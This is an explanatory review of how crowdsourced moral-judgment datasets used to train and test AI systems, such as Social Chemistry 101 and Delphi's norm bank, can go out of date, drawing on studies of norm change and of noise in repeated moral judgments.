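# Stale Precedents and Shifting Social Norms in AI Moral Judgment Datasets

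## What a stored moral verdict is and how it goes out of date

Since about 2020, researchers have built large collections of human judgments about everyday conduct and used them to train and test AI systems. A typical entry pairs a short description of an act with someone's opinion of it, such as "acceptable", "wrong" or "rude". A stored verdict is a judgment of this kind kept for later use by an AI system. Most stored verdicts concern social norms, the shared, informal rules about what behaviour is appropriate in a given situation, such as whether one may turn down a home-cooked meal or keep a partner's dog out of the bed.

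Researchers tend to collect verdicts once, over a few months, and then reuse them for years, during which norms may move. Drift is a real change, between two dates, in the verdict a population would give on the same case. A stored verdict is stale when the population it came from would no longer give it. The sure way to detect staleness is to ask people again, because the record alone doesn't show it. An easier check is when the original answers were collected, which can give reason to suspect staleness, but for at least one widely used collection even finding that date takes some investigation.

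### The parts of a record

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presents 292,000 "rules of thumb" about 104,000 everyday situations. One row in the copy hosted on Hugging Face describes the situation "not eating the food my coworkers wife made", taken from a post on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. A crowd worker (someone paid to do short online tasks), identified only as number 87, wrote the rule, "It's rude to refuse a meal someone made for you." Worker 42 then split the rule into an action, refusing the meal, and a judgment, "it's rude", and filled in a set of scores.

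Moral judgment is rated from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), and the meal is rated −1. Expected agreement runs from 0 to 4, and the 3 in this row means that perhaps 75 to 90% of people would agree. The cultural pressure score of −1 means there is mild pressure against refusing. The act is legal.

The −1 records the judgment already in the rule, not worker 42's own opinion. Forbes and colleagues told workers to transcribe that judgment and to express any disagreement through the agreement score. That score is a guess about other people's views, so the record consists of one person's statement of a norm and another person's estimate of how popular it is. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the rules had a single annotator and only 400 went to 50 people each. For the rest, the claim that "the population" held the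 verdict was an inference even when the record was new.

The available records only partly identify who gave a verdict. Forbes and colleagues describe their 137 workers as a group: 89% identified as white, 55% were women, and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. The public file includes worker numbers but no demographic details, so Galarnyk and colleagues had to ask the dataset's creators for those details.

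No column shows when worker 87 wrote the rule or when worker 42 scored it. The row includes the Reddit post's identifier, which could be used to find when the quarrel was posted, but the workers wrote and scored the rule later. Forbes and colleagues took their r/AmItheAsshole titles from a collection described by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi in *Scruples* (2020), with posts from November 2018 to April 2019. According to Galarnyk and colleagues, the workers did the annotation between November 2019 and May 2020. Dating the verdict by its post would therefore place it between six months and a year and a half too early.

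### The main collections and their dates

In Scruples, Lourie and colleagues kept the forum's votes, 626,714 of them on 32,766 stories. In one story, the writer shuts the door on an insurance salesman after saying "Sorry, not interested", and a friend calls this rude. All seven voters said the salesman was in the wrong. Vote counts are more useful than a single label for judging how easily a verdict could go out of date, because a small shift in opinion can flip a four-to-three verdict but probably not a unanimous one. However, the counts are small, with a median of eight votes per story.

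*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) provides the fullest record of the same forum, with 148,691 posts and 18.5 million comments from 8 June 2013 to 30 April 2020, all timestamped. After 18 hours, a bot attaches the forum's official verdict to a post, based on the top-scoring comment. The verdict that later users of the data treat as the community's judgment may therefore be the judgment of whoever was online that day.

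ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, tests whether language models can predict basic moral judgments. Its commonsense morality section mixes one- or two-sentence scenarios from crowd workers with longer ones from Reddit. The researchers deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing. Verdicts with near-universal support probably age slowly, so ETHICS may be less prone to going out of date than the Reddit collections.

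In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) merged five collections, including the three named above, into the Commonsense Norm Bank of 1.7 million judgments. They used it to train Delphi, a model that answers moral questions in a short phrase ("helping a friend spread fake news" gets "it's bad"). In a later account of the project, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues attribute about 1.5 million of the judgments to Social Chemistry 101, which had only 292,000 rules. Much of the growth came from rewording, so the bank is less varied than its size suggests. The Delphi team presented each action with and without its situation, and also put both versions as questions. They turned rules into statements to accept and, with the judgment reversed, statements to reject. A single rule about refusing meals can thus become half a dozen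 training examples, all as old as the rule itself. Moral Stories, the next largest source at 144,000 judgments, also took its norms from Social Chemistry. Nearly the whole bank therefore goes back to norms that a small group of American crowd workers wrote down in about seven months.

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, called norms "ever-evolving" in 2021, but they dated their own judgments only loosely, describing them as those of the English-speaking United States "in the 21st century". As Fitzgerald recounts in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (2024), Talat and colleagues objected that such a model can at best express the views of one part of a population during one period, while its answers sound like timeless instructions. This seems right as a description of the data, but how much it matters in practice depends on how fast the verdicts go out of date, which the objection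 alone does not establish.

Researchers still use these old collections. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment on 135 dilemmas selected from the collection of Nguyen and colleagues, which ends in April 2020. Participants judged a dilemma, saw how Reddit users had split on it, and judged it again. Of those who saw the split, 15.9% changed their verdict or lost confidence, compared with 5.3% of a control group that did not see it, so votes more than five years old still influenced people's opinions. The study was about social influence, not the age of verdicts, but it also collected new verdicts on the old dilemmas. Before seeing any votes, 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas, which comes to about 32 new verdicts per dilemma. However, these participants were recruited through Prolific,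 so any difference between their verdicts and the old ones could reflect the change of respondents as well as the passage of time.

### Case repositories and precedent

A case repository is a curated collection of described situations with verdicts, meant to guide an AI system by example. It keeps the verdicts outside the model, whereas Delphi learned its verdicts in training. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to build such a repository and tried it on requests for legal advice.

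For the first cases, Feng and colleagues collected 33 questions, many from the forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American users asks what legal strategy to follow. The owner sells the users' data and runs advertisements.

Experts then supply the facts that a verdict should depend on. In August 2023, 20 legal experts from the United States and Britain met online in six workshops, reviewed the cases with several styles of AI reply, and explained what made a reply suitable. For the game company, they wanted to know, among other things, whether it operates in states with a privacy law, whether minors play, and whether the advertisers also collect data.

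The researchers used GPT-4 to write variants of the cases, giving it a case, one of the experts' dimensions and the number of variants to write. When asked for three variants on the advertisers' data practices, it described a company whose advertisers collect no data, one whose advertisers collect data for themselves, and one whose advertisers share the data they collect.

The verdicts come from members of the public, who work as crowd workers. They see a case with five possible replies, ranging from a content warning or a refusal to a specific answer that cites laws. They rate each reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, for possible harm to themselves and for possible harm to others who ask the same thing. They can also correct the variants that the model wrote. Unlike in Social Chemistry, they judge the AI system's reply rather than the conduct of the person who asked. When a new question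 arrives, the system is meant to look for similar cases and use the verdicts on them as guidance.

Feng and colleagues say little about revising verdicts and leave it to future work. They want to add a case whenever a query has no close match in the repository, and they want experts and laypeople to "continually update" what the AI system draws on. They were still looking for a measure of when a case has enough ratings, and they give no rule for seeking new ratings on a case that already has enough or for withdrawing a verdict. If a missing match triggers new work, the best-covered subjects will get the least of it, and their verdicts will become the oldest in the repository. In the game company case, an old verdict could become wrong because the right reply depends on which states have privacy laws, and legislatures keep passing them.

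Feng and colleagues took their model from the courts, which have long dealt with old decisions. A precedent is an earlier decided case that guides or binds the decision of a later, similar one. American law develops largely in this way, as principles emerge from successive rulings. A precedent is overruled when a body with the power to do so decides that it no longer counts. Courts have developed tests for when to overrule, but the repository proposal includes neither a test nor a body that could apply one.

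### Three uses of a verdict

How much harm a stale verdict does, and how easily anyone can repair it, depends on what the verdict is for.

A verdict used as a training label shapes the model's internal parameters, where it is no longer visible. Correcting the record afterwards does not change a model already trained on it, so the model has to be trained again. Even retraining may not be enough. When trained on only 0.1% of the training examples, Delphi still agreed with 86.9% of the verdicts that Jiang and colleagues had held back for testing. A good part of its moral judgment therefore seems to come from the text and commonsense data on which its underlying model was trained earlier, and that material can also go out of date.

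It is easier to see when a retrieved example, such as one in a case repository, has gone out of date. The system looks up the verdict when it receives a query, so a maintainer can change the next answer by editing the entry, without retraining. However, a single stale entry can affect many answers. One label among 1.7 million has little influence, but if a stale verdict is the closest match to a common question, the system will consult it every time that question comes up.

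Outdated verdicts are less obvious when they serve as a test's answer key. The key stays fixed while models change, so a model that reflects current norms loses marks wherever the key is stale, and a model that learned the old norms gains them. Delphi's headline result, 92.8% agreement with held-back verdicts, gives no information about staleness because the questions and the training data came from the same bank. In the same comparison, GPT-4 reached 79.5% without examples to imitate. Most of that gap probably reflects Delphi's practice with the bank's format and its annotators' habits, but if norms had moved, that would also affect the gap and could not be distinguished from the other effects.

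In August 2024, Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 language models how many people would agree with each of the 400 heavily annotated Social Chemistry rules. They compared the replies with human answers from 2019 and 2020, and listed the gap of more than four years among the study's limitations. The models' answers were mostly closest to those of annotators under 40. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models under-represent older people, and they may well be right. But if public opinion had since shifted towards what younger annotators already thought in 2020, a model that estimated 2024 opinion perfectly would have produced a similar result. Telling the two explanations apart would require new answers from people of all ages.

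### Four causes of staleness

Attitudes can change while everything else about a case stays the same. Forbes and colleagues showed their workers example rules, including "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores." If shoppers came to see tipping cashiers as ordinary good manners, that rule would be stale. This is the simplest form of drift, and it calls for a new verdict. Measuring how often it happens would take repeated surveys.

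Circumstances can change while attitudes stay the same. Another of the sample rules is "It's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost." In the spring of 2020, a handshake could pass on a dangerous infection, and a person with unchanged views about sportsmanship and harming others would have advised against it. The pandemic reached the United States midway through the seven months in which workers wrote and scored the rules. Two verdicts in the same file may therefore have been made under different circumstances, and without a date column nobody can sort them. Deleting the rule in 2020 would have been a mistake, because circumstances can change back, as they did for handshakes. It would have been better to add the missing condition, "unless an infection is going round."

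The meanings of words can also change. One row in the collection holds the rule "Ghosting people is rude", where ghosting means cutting off contact with someone without explanation. If people also began to use the word for leaving a message unanswered over a weekend, the rule would also apply to a much milder act than its author had in mind, even though nobody's opinion of the original act had changed. The description would then need rewriting, because a new vote on the old wording would record a change of opinion that never happened.

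Finally, the population that answers can change even if no individual in it does. The seven people who sided against the salesman were whoever happened to read the forum that day in 2018 or 2019. If the forum had since filled up with salespeople, the same story might get a different tally. Something similar may have happened on r/AmItheAsshole, where Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of posts with the verdict "not the asshole" fell from 65.32% in 2018 to 55.14% in 2019, the two years in which participation grew most. Ten points is a large drop for one year, though they describe the shares as consistent because that verdict kept its majority in both years. New voters could explain the drop, but so could new kinds of quarrel, because the two years' posts are different cases. The only way to tell would be to put the same posts to both sets of voters.

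## How fast everyday norms change

Psychologists including Kimmo Eriksson of Mälardalen University and Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies, both in Sweden, have twice taken an old survey of everyday behaviour and put the same questions to new people. The questions, such as how appropriate it is to argue on a bus, are much closer to the contents of Social Chemistry 101 than the usual poll questions about abortion or the death penalty. The results suggest that most everyday norms change slowly, and that the few that change faster tend to change in the same direction in very different countries.

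### Twenty years in 22 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger comparison. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in ten situations, including a funeral, a library, a job interview and a party. Each person rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". The researchers recoded the ratings to run from −2.5 to 2.5, so zero is the midpoint between disapproval and approval.

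Michele Gelfand and colleagues had asked about 12 of these behaviours, in the same ten situations, between 2000 and 2003. The main comparison covers 22 societies that took part both times. These are the changes, averaged over the ten situations:

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
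| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 90.9% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59.1% |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 40.9% |
| Singing | 0.00 | 40.9% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45.5% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36.4% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Overall, ratings became more permissive by only 0.03 points, partly because rises and falls cancel out. But the individual changes are modest too. Ignoring direction, ratings of the 12 behaviours moved by about 0.2 points on average, or 4% of the scale, in two decades. A yes-or-no verdict flips only if the average rating crosses zero, and a rise of half a point would do that only where people had mildly disapproved to begin with. The researchers stress how similar the two sets of ratings look. People mostly still find inappropriate what they found inappropriate around 2000.

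The larger changes are probably real, since sampling error is unlikely to have raised the rating for crying in all 22 societies. However, a difference between the two surveys could have affected every country at once. For example, participants in the older survey rated every combination, while those in the newer one each rated only some.

The researchers correctly predicted two of three changes in norms. They expected societies to put more weight on personal liberty and care for others, and less on purity, so they predicted that norms would loosen overall, tighten for inconsiderate behaviour and loosen for vulgar behaviour. They classified the behaviours by asking participants what the main problem with each would be for someone who disapproved of it. Norms loosened slightly overall and tightened for behaviour participants called inconsiderate, but also tightened for behaviour they called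 vulgar.

The researchers suggest that vulgarity offends bystanders, so a society that grows more considerate might object more to public vulgarity even while caring less about purity. That could be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it covers only a dozen behaviours. They cite cursing as a vulgar act that people now judge more strictly, yet its average rating rose a little. It seems safest to treat the direction of change for vulgar acts as unknown.

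Some changes in the table may also reflect changed circumstances rather than changed attitudes. The 90-society study found that people rate more common behaviours as more appropriate (a correlation of 0.84 across the 150 combinations), and far more people carry music with them now than in 2000. This may explain some of the rise for headphones.

Two measurements can't show whether a norm moved steadily, moved all at once in the last few years, or swung back and forth. The researchers also used convenience samples. 55% of the new participants were students, and the average age was 27. The researchers adjusted for age and gender, but they could not adjust for every other difference between students and the general public.

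In *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, Mälardalen University's summary for the public, Eriksson points out that people all over the world object to headphones at a funeral and accept them on the street. Ratings differed far more between situations than between societies, and far more than they changed over 20 years. A stored verdict that leaves out the setting is therefore more likely to mislead because of that omission than because of its age.

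### Fifty years in the United States

The other comparison reaches further back but covers only one country. In 1974 the psychologists Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard published American college students' ratings of 15 behaviours in 15 situations. They took the behaviours from diaries that students kept for a day, so the list includes belching and mumbling. In January 2023, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova repeated the exercise with 555 Americans (*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, 2023). They kept the original scale, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and 14 of the behaviours, dropping sleeping because people don't do it consciously.

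They also asked participants how loud, aggressive and pleasurable each behaviour was, and how much space it took up. Loudness, aggression and space stood for negative externalities, the economic term for an act's harmful effects on other people. Pleasure stood for the benefit to the person acting.

Most of the 14 behaviours were rated somewhat less appropriate than in 1974, with the largest falls for fighting and arguing. Their 2023 ratings were 0.71 and 2.21, compared with 7.06 for talking. An index combining all four qualities explained 64% of the variation in how much ratings changed. In an analysis that separated negative effects on others from pleasure, only the negative effects predicted the change. Pleasure did help explain how appropriate people find a behaviour today.

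One proposed explanation for changes in everyday norms is that people voice some reasons and keep others to themselves. Someone who wants a stranger to stop shouting in an elevator can say that it disturbs everyone else, which may persuade the stranger or a bystander. Hardly anyone defends the shouting by saying how enjoyable it is. If people keep hearing complaints about disturbance but rarely hear enjoyment offered as a defense, opinion should gradually turn against loud and aggressive acts.

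The comparison covers only fourteen behaviours, and the participants were students in the 1970s but a mixed group of adults in 2023. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova reply that in 2023 the ratings of young and old, liberals and conservatives, and people with and without degrees correlated at 0.97 or more. These correlations suggest that the groups rank the behaviours in much the same order, but they would be just as high if one group were harsher overall or used more of the scale. The general fall since 1974 could therefore be partly due to the change of sample. The fall for arguing is easier to believe, because its ratings also fell in most of the 22 societies.

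### Moral argument theory

Eriksson and Strimling developed moral argument theory to explain why public opinion on moral questions tends to drift in one direction. The theory is based on the idea that some reasons persuade a wider range of people than others. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the theory and tests it across countries.

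The theory starts from two kinds of moral argument. "Individualizing" arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, such as the claim that an act is cruel or that a rule denies someone their rights. "Binding" arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, such as the claim that an act betrays the group or breaks with tradition. Surveys in many countries suggest that nearly everyone cares about individualizing arguments, while only some people give binding arguments similar weight. In the theory, those people count as conservatives and everyone else as liberals, which simplifies a range of views into two types.

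On a given issue, one side can usually draw more on arguments that everyone accepts. The case for gay marriage rests mainly on fairness and liberty, and the case against it mainly on purity and authority, so the case for it has what the theory calls an argument advantage. When people discuss the issue, they occasionally change their minds. Liberals who hear both sides switch more often towards the advantaged opinion than away from it. Conservatives find both sides equally persuasive, so they tend to adopt whichever opinion they hear most. As liberals shift, conservatives hear the advantaged opinion more often and shift towards it too, but later.

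Strimling and colleagues turn this into a small model. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *p* its share in the whole population. In each step a person has a chance *d* of hearing an argument and, if it is for the opposite view, a chance *s* of switching. For liberals, the chance of switching away from the advantaged opinion is lower, (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. The changes in one step are then:

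- liberals: *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]
- conservatives: *ds*(*p* − *c*)

Suppose both groups start evenly split, *a* is 0.4 and *ds* is 0.1. In the first step, the liberal share rises from 50% to 51%, and the conservative share doesn't change because *p* and *c* are equal. Conservatives begin to move only in the second step, when *p* is slightly above *c*. A larger advantage or a larger proportion of liberals speeds up the process.

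The assumption about which arguments persuade liberals and conservatives has some experimental support. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) asked 375 people for their views on nine issues before and after they read short arguments. For the claim that it is always wrong for a married person to be unfaithful, the binding argument was that an affair betrays one's closest ally, and the individualizing argument was that it hurts the spouse. Individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives, and binding ones moved conservatives, as the theory requires. Strimling describes this imbalance as a tilt in the debate itself in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*.

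For the cross-national test, Strimling and colleagues asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of 33 moral issues. They gave each opinion an argument advantage between −1 and 1, calculated as the difference between the two sides' scores for harm, fairness and liberty. The scores from the two countries agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then used large international surveys to compare these scores with changes in opinion in 94 societies since the 1980s. The correlation was 0.87 for one preregistered set of ten issues and 0.54 for another of fifteen. It was 0.63 for all 33 issues, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the variation between issues in how opinion changed.

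The estimates are in log odds per decade, which is hard to picture, so the last column below shows how some of them would change the popularity of an opinion that 30% of people hold.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change per decade (log odds) | 30% becomes, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 | 45% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 | 25% |
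| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 | 38% |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 | 42% |
| Lying can be justified | 0.01 | −0.07 | 29% |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | +0.34 | 38% |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 | 33% |
| One should follow a superior's instructions even when one disagrees | −0.32 | 0.00 | 30% |

The theory predicts changes in opinion well for homosexuality and divorce but badly for immigrants' rights, where opinion moved against the side with the better arguments. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration changed the facts people were judging. They say less about beating children, where opinion also moved against the prediction despite very clear arguments from harm. Keeping found money is perhaps the most relevant case here, because it is the kind of small dilemma people post on Reddit.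 Neither side had an argument advantage, yet acceptance grew almost as fast as acceptance of divorce, though the data come from only 16 countries.

The mechanism is also in doubt. The correlation between change and binding arguments was −0.65, about as strong as the one for individualizing arguments but in the opposite direction. Fairness and tradition tend to favour opposite sides of an issue, so a simpler explanation, that tradition and religion lose influence as countries grow richer, would predict many of the same shifts. The theory does correctly predict that opinion moves faster in societies that rely more on individualizing arguments, but the simpler explanation might predict that too.

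In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) checked how well three methods would have predicted American opinion on 63 moral issues in 2018, using survey data up to 2010. Assuming no change gave a typical error of 6.7 percentage points. Extending past trends reduced the error to 5.3 points, and using argument advantage reduced it to 4.5. The outcomes were already known, so this was a weaker test than a true forecast. The no-change error is still useful, because leaving an old verdict in place also assumes that opinion hasn't changed. It grew from 2.9 points after two years, some of it due to sampling, to 6.7 after eight. Most of these were contested political issues, and everyday norms probably drift less.

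### Changed minds and new generations

A population's verdict can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement. Moral argument theory describes only the first, but both can happen at the same time.

Cohort replacement and individual changes of mind differ in how fast they can shift opinion. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly a sixth of the adult population is replaced in a decade. If 60% of the new adults approve of something and only 30% of the old people who died did, approval rises by five points in ten years. Even if all of the new adults approved and none of those who died had, approval would rise by only about 17 points. By this rough arithmetic, the growing acceptance of homosexuality in the example above, from 30% to 45% in a decade,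 is too fast for cohort replacement to be the main cause. Changes of mind are not limited in this way, and they can also be reversed.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines how often adults change their minds for good. It uses panels from the long-running American General Social Survey, conducted between 2006 and 2014, which questioned the same people three times over four years. If people update their views, a new answer should persist, so the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If people have settled views and their answers only fluctuate around them, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

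One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer at the second interview. If these changes were random, about half of those people, or 129, would have kept their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That is arguably too low, because the 129 would also have included people whose views had changed for good. If everyone whose view had changed for good kept their new answer and the rest split evenly, there would be about 37 such people, still under 2% of the sample.

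Of the 183 questions Kiley and Vaisey examined, about 40% showed no sign of lasting change, and on most of the rest, less than 1% of people seemed to have changed their views for good within two years. Views on gender, family and race were mostly settled by the age of 18. Gay rights were the clearest exception, as people revised their views on all six questions. Opinion on legalizing marijuana also changed a great deal over the period they studied, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to new generations.

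Jansson and Strimling disagree with the general picture. They argue that American moral opinion has moved too quickly for generational differences to explain and that both liberals and conservatives have changed their views. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because if one percent of people changed their views every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would shift five points in a decade, about as much as cohort replacement in the example above. Kiley and Vaisey also acknowledge that their method would miss a shift that moved everyone's answers by the same amount in the same direction, which a drifting norm might produce. Four years is also a short time to follow someone. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major life events and argues for a model in which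 early views have a lasting influence but adults can still adapt.

### Which stored verdicts are likely to move

Most everyday verdicts should stay accurate for decades. The rules in Social Chemistry 101 are now about seven years old. Ratings for crying in public changed more between the two surveys than those for any other behaviour. If they rose steadily, seven years would account for less than 0.2 points on a scale five points wide. Verdicts near the dividing line are the exception, because even a small change in ratings can reverse them. Opinion on contested public issues, such as those Gallup asks Americans about every year, can also change much faster.

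The reason behind a verdict can help maintainers decide which verdicts to check first. Rules that tolerate noise, aggression or other impositions on bystanders may now be too lenient. Rules against acts that bother nobody, such as quietly eating or crying where others can see, may be too strict, especially if they rest mainly on custom. This approach will miss some cases, such as found money, so maintainers would also want to check a few verdicts at random.

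The two routes of change also affect whom to survey. Resurveying the original Social Chemistry workers would reveal changed minds but miss cohort replacement, since none of them would be new adults. A fresh sample that included people who were still children in 2020 could detect both. But with changes this small, a repeat survey also has to allow for retest noise, because some people will answer the same question differently a few weeks later without a lasting change of mind.

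## Telling real change from noise in crowdsourced verdicts

To find out whether a dataset has drifted, researchers can put the same cases to comparable people years later, with the same wording and answer options, and compare the two sets of verdicts. Some verdicts will differ even if no norm has changed. People contradict themselves from one week to the next, new raters differ from old ones, a change of instructions can shift answers, and a label based on one or two opinions depends partly on chance. Since everyday norms seem to change slowly, any of these effects could be larger than the drift.

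### Repeating the question years later

A repeat survey can use the original raters, now older, or a new sample that resembles them as they were then, and the two can give different results. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, used dilemmas in which sacrificing one person saves several. A panel that judged the dilemmas again after eight years showed no overall change, but a more recent sample, matched in age to the earlier one, was more willing to endorse the sacrifice. This looks like cohort replacement, which a survey of the original raters alone would miss. However, only asking the same people again can show how many individuals changed their judgments.

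Keeping the wording fixed matters because different wording can change people's verdicts. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment by Kusev and colleagues on the trolley problem, in which hitting a switch kills one workman and saves five. Earlier versions asked people to say yes or no to one action. Kusev and colleagues also spelled out what would happen to everyone if nobody hit the switch, and asked people to choose between the two sacrifices. More people were willing to sacrifice the one workman when they read the fuller description.

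The conditions under which people answer can matter just as much. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) gave the trolley problem to 119 Japanese students. The share who favoured the sacrifice was 52.9% when they answered on intuition, 43.7% when they deliberated and 37.0% after a group discussion. This 16-point gap arose without any change in norms. A maintainer who moved a task from patient volunteers to hurried paid workers could get a similar gap and mistake it for drift.

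The number of raters per item also needs to stay the same, and should preferably be large. Suppose a dataset stores the majority verdict of a randomly chosen panel, and a second random panel of the same size judges the same act on the same day. If *q* is the chance that a panel's majority calls the act wrong, the two verdicts differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The table shows how often that happens when nobody has changed their mind.

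| Share of the population holding the majority view | One rater per panel | Five raters | 51 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 14% |
| 75% | 38% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | practically 0% |

Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 had a single annotator. For rules on which opinion splits three to one, replacing that annotator with another would flip more than a third of the labels.

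### How often people contradict themselves

The same person may not give the same verdict twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas on a seven-point scale twice, 6 to 8 days apart. They changed the characters' names between sessions to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. On average, 14% of participants moved to the opposite side of the midpoint, ranging from 8 to 20% depending on the dilemma. Roughly another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

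Some of these people might have thought the matter over and changed their minds for good. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time, about a week later. The odds of switching in this round were about five times as high for people who had already switched sides between the first two. This suggests that most of them were torn between the two answers and had not settled on a new one. Only about a fifth of the switches came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them.

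The time between the two judgments affects how many answers change. When Chen and colleagues' control group judged Reddit dilemmas twice within one survey, only 5.3% of answers changed or were given with less confidence the second time. This figure is not strictly comparable with those from studies that used different dilemmas. But people can also remember what they said a few minutes earlier, so a retest within one survey probably understates the noise that would affect a comparison across years.

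Two studies of kidney allocation followed people over more sessions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. They ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. The samples were small, with 19 people in one experiment and 52 in the other after the researchers excluded those who had answered less than half the questions.

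In the larger experiment, over 99% of answers favoured the same patient in each of the three easy pairs, and individuals hardly ever changed their answers. In the three controversial pairs, people gave their usual answer 86 to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people were consistent on every repeated pair. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because in the controversial pairs people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They changed their answers most often when the considerations they cared about were nearly balanced between the two patients.

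A small shift in opinion will flip close verdicts first, but noise also flips those verdicts most often, so anyone checking a dataset will struggle to tell which one caused a change.

### The larger kidney study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with far more people. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart on average and spanned up to two weeks. Each contained 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes.

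Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. In the two easiest, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the two hardest, the features split four against four. In one of these, patient A had waited longer, could work more hours, had a normal weight and had no convictions. Patient B had more dependents, would gain five more years of life, didn't drink and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

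Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. *Response stability* is the share of times a person chose their usual answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who picked patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 20% on the hardest.

These figures are lower than the share of people who would give different answers on two occasions. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability *e*, any two of their answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). An *e* of 6% gives about 11%, and an *e* of 20% gives 32%. The true average chances that two answers differ are probably somewhat lower, because some people are much steadier than others. The distinction matters because the correction below uses the chance that two answers differ.

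*Model stability* measures whether a person seems to follow the same decision rule from one session to the next. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to the person's 60 choices. They then had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. If *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of pairs on which the models agree and *p*<sub>exp</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

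model stability = (*p*<sub>obs</sub> − *p*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>exp</sub>)

Identical models score 1, and two models that agree on 80% of pairs, when they would agree on 50% by chance, score 0.6. Scores fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

Low model stability doesn't prove that someone's values have shifted, because 60 choices only roughly determine a decision rule. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of that participant agreed on only about 88% of pairs. For real people the figure was about 80%, so much of the apparent inconsistency came from the fitting.

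Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Decision model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with fairly simple models and relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features in play, then narrowed down in the same way |
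| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many features, but changed how much each one counted |

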